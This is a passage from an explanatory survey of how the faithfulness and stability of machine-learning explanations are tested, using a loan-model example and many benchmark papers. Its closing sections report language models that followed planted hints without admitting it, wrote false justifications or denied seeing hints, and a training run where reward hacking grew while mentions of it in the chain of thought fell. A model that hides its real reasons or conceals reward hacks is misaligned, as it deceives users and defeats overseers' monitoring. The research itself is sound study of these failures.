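Some explanations are useful mainly as rankings. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, tested rankings of image pixels by removing them from most to least important and plotting the score along the way. If s₀ is the starting score and sₖ the score after k of d steps, the area under the curve is:

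area = (1/d) × sum over k = 1 to d of (sₖ₋₁ + sₖ)/2

A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a low area is better. The insertion test runs the other way, starting from an empty or blurred input and restoring the most important features first, and a high area is better. The loan model has three distinct rankings, because B and C can trade places:

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
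|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.55 |
| A, B, C | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.52 |
| B, A, C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.62 |

The ranking B, A, C does worst on deletion and best on insertion. C adds nothing once B is present, so a ranking should put C last to raise the score quickly, but it has to remove B and C together to lower the score quickly.

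*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar split for images, with sharply focused importance maps doing better on deletion and spread-out maps doing better on insertion. It treats deletion as the better test because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black one.

These conflicts arise even though all eight combinations of the three loan features describe ordinary applicants. Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature model on which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first for the same input. Choosing between conflicting metrics is a separate problem from how removing features changes the input, which has been the main criticism of these tests.

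### Inputs unlike anything in training

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) cites an example from the RISE paper in which hiding about 4% of an image's pixels changed the classification. The model may have relied on those pixels, or it may have reacted to the blanked-out areas themselves, because an image with hidden pixels is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model was trained on.

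Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, an image classifier, had 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, so the drop to 0.5% is weak evidence that the missing pixels were important.

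Removing part of an input can also introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if the tester restores an oval patch of an image onto a plain background, the classifier may detect a balloon.

A model's developer could inflate the scores by exploiting the difference between ordinary texts and the shortened ones used in these tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrated this. On a dataset of medical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, about the same as LIME's inflated score of 0.66. The model's performance on the task did not change.

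Researchers have tried three remedies: retraining the model after removing parts of the input, replacing the removed parts with realistic values, and training the model from the start on inputs with missing parts.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues called their remedy ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. It works as follows:

1. Use the explainer to rank the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
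2. Replace the top-ranked share of each image, for instance 10% or 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

If the explainer found the informative pixels, models retrained without them should do worse than models retrained after random removal. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a related gradient method did no better than random removal, and often did worse. All three had appeared to work when the models were not retrained. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did far better than random removal.

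ROAR cannot show whether a single explanation is faithful, because each result depends on the explanations of every image in the dataset and comes from a retrained model rather than the one that made the prediction. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction between deletion without retraining, which measures a particular model, and ROAR, which indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

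A toy experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates the difference, though they use it to argue for retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining (ROAR), accuracy held until the informative features were being removed. But all 16 features also shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model like theirs puts weight on the uninformative features to cancel it, so removing them hurts the original model. ROAR's result was correct about the data, but an explanation of that model should have mentioned the uninformative features because the model used them.

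Another difficulty is that two features may carry the same information. A retrained model can then use the second when the first is missing, so accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Hooker and colleagues handle this by measuring accuracy at several removal levels and looking for a sudden drop. The pattern of removed pixels or words can also reveal the class to the new model, because an explainer chooses them partly according to the class it is explaining.

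ROAR may also favour the wrong explanations. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both ROAR and ROAD, a variant that needs less computation because it fills in removed pixels from their neighbours instead of retraining. An explainer could therefore rank higher by blurring its output.

### Realistic replacements

A tester can instead keep the original model and replace the removed parts of the input with values similar to those in its training data. This tests the explanation of a single prediction, but the result depends on the replacement values chosen.

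Test results also depend on the baseline, meaning the values that stand in for missing input. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image, to avoid sharp edges that could suggest a shape. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often guess what lies under a small blurred patch. Bhatt and colleagues list other baselines, including an input with a score near zero, the average of the training data, and values from a model that has learned to generate realistic data. *GANMEX* uses this last kind of baseline to produce explanations rather than to test them. It generates a realistic image of a rival class and explains why the model chose one class over the other.

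More realistic replacement values can put back more of the removed information. Suppose the tester removes missed payments and short history from the loan applicant and replaces them with values typical of people on low incomes. If 60% of those people have at least one of the two risk factors, the average score after removal is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The comprehensiveness of {B, C} is then 0.2, compared with 0.5 when both were replaced with "no". The bank's model is the same in both tests, but with the realistic values, part of the effect of B and C is counted as an effect of low income, because low income helps to predict them.

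That is a poor test of whether the explanation "missed payments and short history" describes what the model did with a complete file, though it may be what someone wants to know about an applicant whose file has gaps.

### Models trained to accept gaps

The third remedy is to train the model on texts with hidden words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this with RoBERTa, a language model whose original training included filling in a small share of hidden words. While adapting it to each task, they left half of the texts in every training batch intact and hid a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. As a result, a text with any set of words hidden resembles texts the model saw in training.

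Across 16 datasets, this training did not reduce performance on complete texts, although it sometimes took about twice as long. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train stably on two artificial reasoning tasks. With every word hidden, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common answer. Models trained with gaps matched that guess, as they should when they have no other information.

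Madsen and colleagues also checked whether texts with hidden words were still unfamiliar to the model. They recorded the network's internal activations on texts with randomly hidden words, then used a statistical test to see whether the texts in the faithfulness test produced unusual activations. The statistical test consistently found nothing unusual only when the model had been trained on texts with hidden words. Such a result does not prove that none of the inputs were unfamiliar.

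The faithfulness test hides the words that an explanation ranks highest, recomputes the explanation for the remaining text, and repeats this until no words are left. It measures the model's performance after each step, and the score is the area between this performance curve and the curve for hiding random words. A score of 0% means the explanation did no better than random, and 100% means performance fell at once to the level of a blank text. On movie-review sentences, plain gradients scored 40%, and one gradient method that kept the signs scored −12%. Removing each word in turn and recording the signed effect scored 171%, and a search for the most damaging order of removal scored 187%. Scores can exceed 100% because hiding only the words that support the correct label can push the model towards the wrong one.

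The two best methods were bound to do well because one changes the input in the same way as the test, and the other searches directly for explanations that score well on it. Madsen and colleagues present this as an advantage, arguing that optimising for a sound test yields better explanations. This makes it even more important that the test is sound.

Madsen and colleagues note that this remedy can measure faithfulness for a single prediction, and on the model that people actually use. They ran their experiments on whole test sets, though, because one text cannot support a statistical conclusion. The remedy does not help with a model already trained in the ordinary way, because training a second version with gaps would produce a different model, whose explanations might not apply to the first. It also relies on a type of language model with a built-in symbol for a hidden word, and Madsen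 and colleagues leave models that generate text to future work.

### A benchmark on 32 datasets

Most of this research used images or text, but many consequential decisions, such as those in lending, use tables of data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, May 2026) compared three explainers on 32 tabular datasets: LIME, Kernel SHAP (the version of SHAP that works with any model) and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how the prediction changes.

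The researchers trained three models on each dataset: a logistic regression and two kinds of decision-tree ensemble. They picked up to five cases per class that all three models got right, and up to five that all three got wrong. They divided the results into ten bands, from 50% to 100%, by the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. They also separated right cases from wrong ones, which made 20 groups.

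Two of their five metrics concern faithfulness. The faithfulness estimate measures how well attributions match the changes in the prediction when the tester alters features, from −1 to 1. Selectivity is a deletion curve. Two others measure sensitivity, or instability under slight changes to the input, on average and at worst. The table gives the lowest and highest of the 20 group averages:

| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
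|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.21 to 3.14 | 0.52 to 12.80 |

Feature ablation leads on the faithfulness estimate largely because the explainer and the metric both alter features and record the change, as Pereira and colleagues recognise. The explanation (0.2, 0, 0) has the same advantage on the loan model under single deletions. Feature ablation's lead disappears on selectivity, where the three explainers score within 0.05 of one another in every group. Without a random ranking for comparison, it is hard to tell whether all three do well or poorly on this metric.

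LIME's weak faithfulness may be partly due to its settings. In the benchmark, it used 200 altered copies per case instead of the default 5,000, and the datasets had 93 features on average. Pereira and colleagues themselves suspect that the size of LIME's neighbourhood contributed to the result.

The fifth metric, complexity, measures how widely an attribution spreads over the features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, then:

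complexity = −sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ

In the top performance band, explanations of wrong predictions had an average complexity of 5.2 for Kernel SHAP, 5.0 for LIME and 2.6 for feature ablation. An explanation that divided its weight equally among about 185 features would score 5.2, and one that divided it equally among 13 would score 2.6.

The paper's main finding is that better models do not reliably get better explanations. Kernel SHAP's faithfulness estimate on correctly predicted cases was 0.57 in the lowest performance band and 0.28 in the highest. Selectivity also fell, from about 0.63 to 0.29. This is an improvement by the paper's definition, but the paper interprets it as a sign that removal had less effect. Correct predictions do not always get more faithful explanations either. LIME tended to do worse on incorrectly predicted cases, but in the highest band its faithfulness estimate was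 0.50 on incorrectly predicted cases and 0.25 on correctly predicted ones.

Pereira and colleagues suggest, on weaker evidence, that dataset complexity matters more than model performance. The number of features correlated at 0.71 with the complexity metric, but the maximum value of that metric rises with the number of features. The correlations for faithfulness and average sensitivity were only weak to moderate. The performance bands also contain different datasets, so a difference between two bands may come from the data, the models or both.

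## Testing whether an explanation stays the same

A stability test compares one explanation with another, so the tester does not need to know which features the model used. The second explanation comes from one of three experiments, and a poor result means something different in each: rerunning the explainer on the same input and model, changing the input slightly, or replacing the model with another of about equal accuracy.

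### Rerunning, nudging and replacing

Many explainers draw random samples, so their answers can vary when nothing else has changed. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this for LIME by running it R times on one input and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

rerun consistency = average of ρ(run a, run b) over all R(R − 1)/2 pairs

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two runs rank the features identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other. A low average means the ranking a person receives depends largely on chance. Stradiotti and colleagues use ten runs and correlate the attributions themselves instead of their ranks.

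Suppose a low-compute version of SHAP explains the loan refusal using a single random order of switching features. For low income, missed payments and short history, it returns either (0.2, 0.5, 0) or (0.2, 0, 0.5), with equal probability. Any two runs either match exactly or rank the features in opposite orders, so the average correlation between runs is close to 0 over many runs. The average attributions would approach the correct Shapley values, but the applicant receives the result of only one run.

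For small changes to the input, let E(x) be the list of attributions for input x, and let δ be a change no larger than a chosen radius. Two common measures are:

max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

local Lipschitz constant = largest value of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Low values are good because they mean that no nearby input gets a very different explanation. Testers cannot try every nearby input, so they usually add random noise and report the largest change they find, as *DocXEval* (2026) does. The true maximum may be higher. *FRInGe* (2026) uses the name "max sensitivity" for a measure that divides by the size of the change to the input. This makes it closer to a Lipschitz constant, so its figures are not comparable with those of *DocXEval*.

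The loan model shows how the two measures differ. Suppose missed payments and short history can each take any value from 0 to 1, and a low-income applicant has 0.80 for missed payments and 0.79 for short history. Only the larger value affects the score, so the slopes are (0.2, 0.5, 0). If short history rises to 0.81, the slopes become (0.2, 0, 0.5), although the score rises only from 0.700 to 0.705. The max-sensitivity is 0.71. The Lipschitz constant is 100, because a change of length 0.0071 in the inputs is enough to switch the slopes.

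*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) tests whether explanations stay the same when the model changes. It takes pairs of models that predict the same class for an input and measures the overlap between their top k features. A low overlap means that the explanation depends on which model the developer happened to train. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so a low overlap does not show that the explainer failed. According to the paper, it is also not conclusive evidence that the models use different mechanisms.

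High agreement can also hide differences between explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* describes two linear models, one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other with 0.5 and 0.3. Any measure based on rank treats their explanations as identical.

### From adversarial images to LEAF

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied the local Lipschitz constant to explanations in 2018. In 2019, Yeh and colleagues added max-sensitivity, and Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that an imperceptible change to an image can drastically alter the saliency map, an attribution drawn as a picture, while the prediction stays the same. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) recounts this history. The result from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou describes a worst case rather than the effect of ordinary noise, because an attacker chooses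 the changes for their effect on the map.

Other researchers found that explanations can change even without an attacker. Papers from 2019 and 2021 reported that LIME gives inconsistent explanations on repeated runs, because each run draws new altered copies of the input. In 2021, Arun and colleagues found that several gradient-based maps for medical images varied substantially when they retrained the model. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) showed that on German credit data, a feature could count for a prediction in one model and against the same prediction in another. Combining 15 models into an ensemble made the attributions more consistent.

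The LEAF study, *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, tested reruns more systematically in 2021. It took 100 cases from each of four datasets, explained each case 50 times for six kinds of model, and measured how much the sets of top features overlapped (the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union). Neural networks and support vector machines had the least stable explanations. SHAP was slightly more stable than LIME on average, but with both methods the selected features varied greatly in some cases. Stability differed little between correct and incorrect predictions.

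SHAP was perfectly stable on the caffeine data, but that dataset has only 10 features. On datasets with 15, 30 and 279 features, the software had to sample, and the study concluded that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general. The study's measure compares only which features each run selects, so it misses changes in their order or weight.

### When reruns change the leading reason

SHAP explanations can change with the reference sample, even when a model has few features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP five times per case, each time drawing a new sample of 100 reference cases, the sample size used in the software's own tutorials. For one neural network on Give Me Some Credit, a lending dataset with ten features, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On the smaller German Credit and Diabetes datasets,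 the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs.

Whether an explanation appears stable depends on the measure. Hwang and colleagues set thresholds using randomly generated explanations, then counted how many pairs of runs differed by more than the threshold. Almost none did when they measured the distance between the attribution lists, but 10% to 65% did on Give Me Some Credit when they compared the top three features, depending on the model and the sampling method. A tiny shift can reorder attributions that are nearly equal. The order matters in a refusal notice, which gives the applicant an ordered list of reasons without the numbers.

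On the smaller datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanation more than rerunning SHAP did, while on the larger ones rerunning changed it more. Some confident predictions still had unstable explanations.

Replacing the random reference sample with a compact summary of the data, made by the K-Means algorithm, greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the resulting explanations differed from one based on the full training data by more than the top-three threshold, compared with 6% for random samples. Hwang and colleagues do not call this an error, since a summary sets a different reference and so a different target. For a bank that wanted the full-data explanation, though, the reduced variation would not make up for the difference.

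One recommendation is to run SHAP several times and report the spread. In *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos compute a faithfulness score for each rerun and give an interval expected to contain 95% of the scores. On three datasets, the intervals were wider when LIME or SHAP used fewer samples, as expected. The intervals only measure variation between runs, so an error shared by every run would not widen them.

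### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's April 2026 benchmark tests explanations under image changes that real cameras and files produce, whereas most earlier benchmarks only added noise. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it by 50%, added noise, or compressed it heavily as a JPEG. They used about 70,000 images from ImageNet, COCO and CIFAR-10, and four network designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16).

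The four explainers were LIME, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and Grad-CAM. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map, typically 7 by 7 cells, from the activations in a late layer of the network and stretches it to the size of the image.

The benchmark compares two explanations only if the model's top class is the same before and after the change, because otherwise a new explanation may reflect a new prediction. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also report retention, the share of pairs that pass this filter. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) had already restricted max-sensitivity to neighbours with the same prediction.

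Each surviving pair gets three scores:

- structural similarity, which compares the two maps patch by patch
- rank correlation, rescaled as (ρ + 1)/2 so that 0.5 means unrelated rankings
- overlap between the 100 highest values in each map, out of 150,528

The overall score is their average.

The retention figures published in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* are inconsistent. The main paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but even the highest retention it lists for each of the five changes would average only 41%. According to the supplement, 55.3% of ImageNet pairs survived rotation and 71.2% survived noise, while less than 0.1% survived each of the other three changes. The 63.3% is the average for rotation and noise alone. Over all five changes, the average is about 25%, compared with 11.5% for CIFAR-10 and 27–29% for COCO, so the figures do not support the paper's claim that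 predictions were most robust on ImageNet. The averages for each change err in the other direction. The paper gives 30.9% for rotation, which is the result of counting ImageNet as zero, while the supplement's figures give 49.3%.

A retention below 0.1% of 40,000 images is fewer than 40 pairs, yet the paper puts the smallest group at 553. The scores for shifting, brightening and compression are therefore hard to trust. These are the averages over the four networks for rotation and noise alone, calculated from the supplement:

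| Explainer | ImageNet: rotation | ImageNet: noise | CIFAR-10: rotation | CIFAR-10: noise | COCO: rotation | COCO: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Grad-CAM comes first and LIME last in every column. The paper ranks Integrated Gradients above GradientSHAP, but here Integrated Gradients leads clearly only under noise on ImageNet and COCO. The order of the methods is more reliable than the exact scores, because the main paper gives Grad-CAM's ImageNet average as 0.722 but the lowest average for any single network as 0.790, and these cannot both be right.

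The rescaling also makes the rank scores look better than they are. The paper concludes from LIME's score of 0.58 on ImageNet that LIME's ranking of features is comparatively stable, but the correlation before rescaling is only 0.16.

If the object in a photograph turns by 15 degrees, a good saliency map should turn with it, but the benchmark compares the two maps pixel by pixel without first rotating one back. An explainer that followed the object exactly would lose points, and a coarse, blurry map would lose fewer. This favours Grad-CAM and probably accounts for some of the extra instability that the paper attributes to geometric changes. LIME and GradientSHAP also sample at random, so part of their instability may be variation between runs on the same image.

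### Swapping one good model for another

In June 2026, *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* tested SHAP and LIME across groups of similarly accurate models. The researchers trained 85 models each on California house prices and wine quality ratings, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine, all of them built from decision trees. On 50 test inputs per dataset, they checked five relations that ought to hold if the explanations were faithful:

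1. Top against bottom: changing the feature with the largest attribution moves the prediction more than changing the one with the smallest.
2. Shared top feature: if two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction.
3. Different top features: if two models have different top features, each model is more sensitive to its own than the other model is.
4. Irrelevant features: changing a feature with an attribution near zero has little effect on the prediction or the explanation.
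5. Proportion: the effects of changing the top two features are in about the same ratio as their attributions.

The table gives the share of violations for each test. The number in brackets is the share of model pairs to which the test applied. Tests without brackets involve only one model at a time.

| Test | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top against bottom | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
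| Shared top feature | 1% (90%) | 2% (97%) | 14% (88%) | 14% (100%) |
| Different top features | 76% (10%) | 72% (3%) | 66% (12%) | too few pairs (<1%) |
| Irrelevant features | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Proportion | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

These explanations did well by the simplest measure of stability, because two models usually had the same top feature. When the top features differed, the difference seldom matched a difference between the models. If a coin flip decided which model was more sensitive to each of the two features, 75% of pairs would fail the test for different top features, and the observed rates are close to that. The paper suggests that such disagreements often come from the explainer rather than the models.

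LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every model. This may be correct, if one feature dominates, or LIME's linear approximation may be hiding real differences between the models. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the paper leaves the question open. The test results also depend on how much the researchers changed each feature, and changing one feature alone can create unrealistic inputs. The paper covers only two small datasets and one broad type of model, which is a weak basis for generalising.

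### Why stability is not faithfulness

An explainer that always gives "low income" as the explanation, whatever the model does, gets a perfect result on all three kinds of stability test. Its Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity are both 0.

Scoring systems can accidentally reward empty explanations. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) computes a "trust score" as a weighted sum of robustness and fidelity. When an explainer gives every feature zero importance, which the paper reports for SHAP on some overfitted models, the framework adds a tiny constant to each value so that the formula still works. If the explainer also returns all zeros for the altered inputs, the explanations are identical and receive the maximum robustness score. With equal weights, this gives an empty explanation half of the maximum trust score from robustness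 alone.

A faithful explanation sometimes has to change. For example, a bank approves an applicant whose only mark against them is missed payments, at a value of 0.79, which gives a score of 0.495. At a value of 0.81, the score is 0.505 and the bank refuses. Shapley values for the decision must add up to 0 for the approval and 1 for the refusal, so they cannot stay the same, however similar the two applicants are.

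*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves a general version of this result. It calls an explainer locally faithful if a large change in the output never comes with nearly identical attributions. If a model's output can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the input, no locally faithful explainer can be stable. Comparing only pairs of inputs with the same prediction avoids this problem, but a correct explanation can still change between them. In the example with values of 0.80 and 0.79, the bank refuses the applicant before and after the change, and the slopes are correct both times but differ because the model has switched from one feature to the other.

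*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should generally be faithful because fragile ones allow several conflicting accounts of the same behaviour. This argument is most convincing when the same explanation is computed more than once. The Shapley values for a fixed model, input and reference are a single list of numbers, so if two runs return different lists, at least one is wrong. Matching lists can also be wrong. *φ-Table* (2025) cites work showing that smoothing and robust training can make explanations less sensitive without keeping them faithful.

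Measures of fit can also miss instability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that grouping a numerical feature into bands changed LIME's attributions but left its local fit to the model essentially constant.

### Comparing the two sensitivities

An explanation ought to change when the input changes in ways that matter to the model, and otherwise stay put. In 2025 Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, turned this idea into a measure called SenC. It works as follows:

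1. Divide the image into segments, about 20 for a CIFAR-10 image.
2. Hide a random 80% of the image, then record how much the model's confidence changes and how well the new explanation correlates with the original. Repeat this with 5,000 random masks.
3. For each segment, add up (1 − change in confidence) over the masks that left it visible. This gives the segment's importance for keeping the prediction the same.
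4. For each segment, add up the correlations between explanations over the same masks. This gives its importance for keeping the explanation the same.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two sets of totals.

A score of 1 means that the prediction and the explanation depend on the segments in the same order. A random explanation should score about 0 on average. An explanation doesn't score higher for being constant, because its totals in step 4 only count how often the masks left each segment visible by chance.

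On simple images of handwritten digits, most of the six explainers scored above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the best explainer, a gradient-based method called DeepLift, scored 0.351. Grad-CAM, the most stable explainer in the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, scored 0.052, almost the same as random explanations. The two studies used different networks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that a high stability score guarantees little. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients did best, and 21 participants also rated these two methods' explanations relatively highly. Those ratings measure plausibility, so they only weakly support a measure of faithfulness.

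Tan acknowledges that hiding parts of an image creates out-of-distribution inputs, and the problem is severe when 80% is hidden. SenC does not measure whether the explanations are correct. An explainer that reversed every ranking, putting the least important segment first, would get the same score as the original, because reversing two rankings leaves the correlation between them unchanged. SenC can also penalise a correct explanation. If a bank's score were 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.5B, the slopes would be 0.2 and 0.5 for every applicant. Removing missed payments would change the score a great deal, but an explanation that correctly reported the slopes would not change.

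## Testing the explanations that language models write

Some language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and most will give reasons afterwards if a user asks. Suppose the bank gives the applicant's file to a language model, which refuses the loan and writes that missed payments suggest a high risk of default. Deletion metrics can't score this explanation as it stands, because it assigns no numbers to features. A reader also can't tell from it whether low income had no effect or the model just didn't mention it.

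Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers often train them further on human ratings, so they learn to give reasons that sound right. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such reasons can be plausible without being faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought needs separate verification before anyone relies on it as an explanation. Most tests of such explanations change the question and compare what the model does with what it wrote.

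### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that pushed language models towards a particular answer, such as an opinion from a supposed expert. The answers shifted, but the explanations did not mention the cause. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test, giving hints to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where models used a hint but denied seeing one.

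Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose developers publish the trained parameters:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, for instance by attributing that answer to a Stanford professor.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a judge, here another language model, decide whether the written reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

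The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases that pass the last step. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall rate was 69.7% over 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the differences between models.

Young also used a second judging method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a different order of hints:

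| What the hint said | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags in the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

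The professor hint ranked second from the bottom under one method and first under the other. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's belief, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A model could mention the professor, which was enough for the keyword search, and still present its answer as the result of independent work.

Figures from different studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study but 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

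Someone who reads only the final answer is less likely to learn of the hint than someone who also reads the reasoning. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may partly reflect length, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

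A hint test gives a result for each kept case, but it works only on questions that the tester has altered. It cannot check the explanation given to the bank's applicant, because the applicant's file contains no planted hint. At most, the applicant could learn how often the same model leaves planted hints out of its explanations.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make this objection to hint tests. They planted hints for three small models and found, like earlier researchers, that at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They then gave those cases two other tests:

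- Replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text mattered.
- Train the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time. If its answer without a chain of thought changes, that step mattered.

The first test classified more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases as faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one. For one of the models, the second test classified at least half of these cases as faithful under every hint and task.

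These results show that the written reasoning often affects the model's answer, but not that the stated reasons are the real ones. Suppose a note from a senior officer leads the bank's model to write that the applicant's payment record is poor, and this sentence then leads it to refuse the application. Replacing the sentence with dots would reverse the decision, so the explanation would pass the first test even though it doesn't tell the applicant about the officer's note.

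Zaman and Srivastava also argue that if the hint is missing only because the explanation is compressed, generating more explanations should bring it out. From n sampled explanations of switched answers, of which c mention the hint, they estimate the chance that at least one of k does:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints in hidden tags or visual markers, more samples made little difference.

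The 0.9 is less reassuring for a user who sees only one explanation. If one explanation in eight mentions the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or 88%, but that user would still not learn of the hint seven times out of eight. The paper is right that omitting a hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, but someone deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know about the hint, whatever the omission is called.

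### Training on written reasoning

The way a developer trains a model can also make its reasoning less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model and looked for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well in training without doing the task as intended.

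Over the course of training, the features of the model's solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. Anyone who used those terms to count shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking far fewer. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

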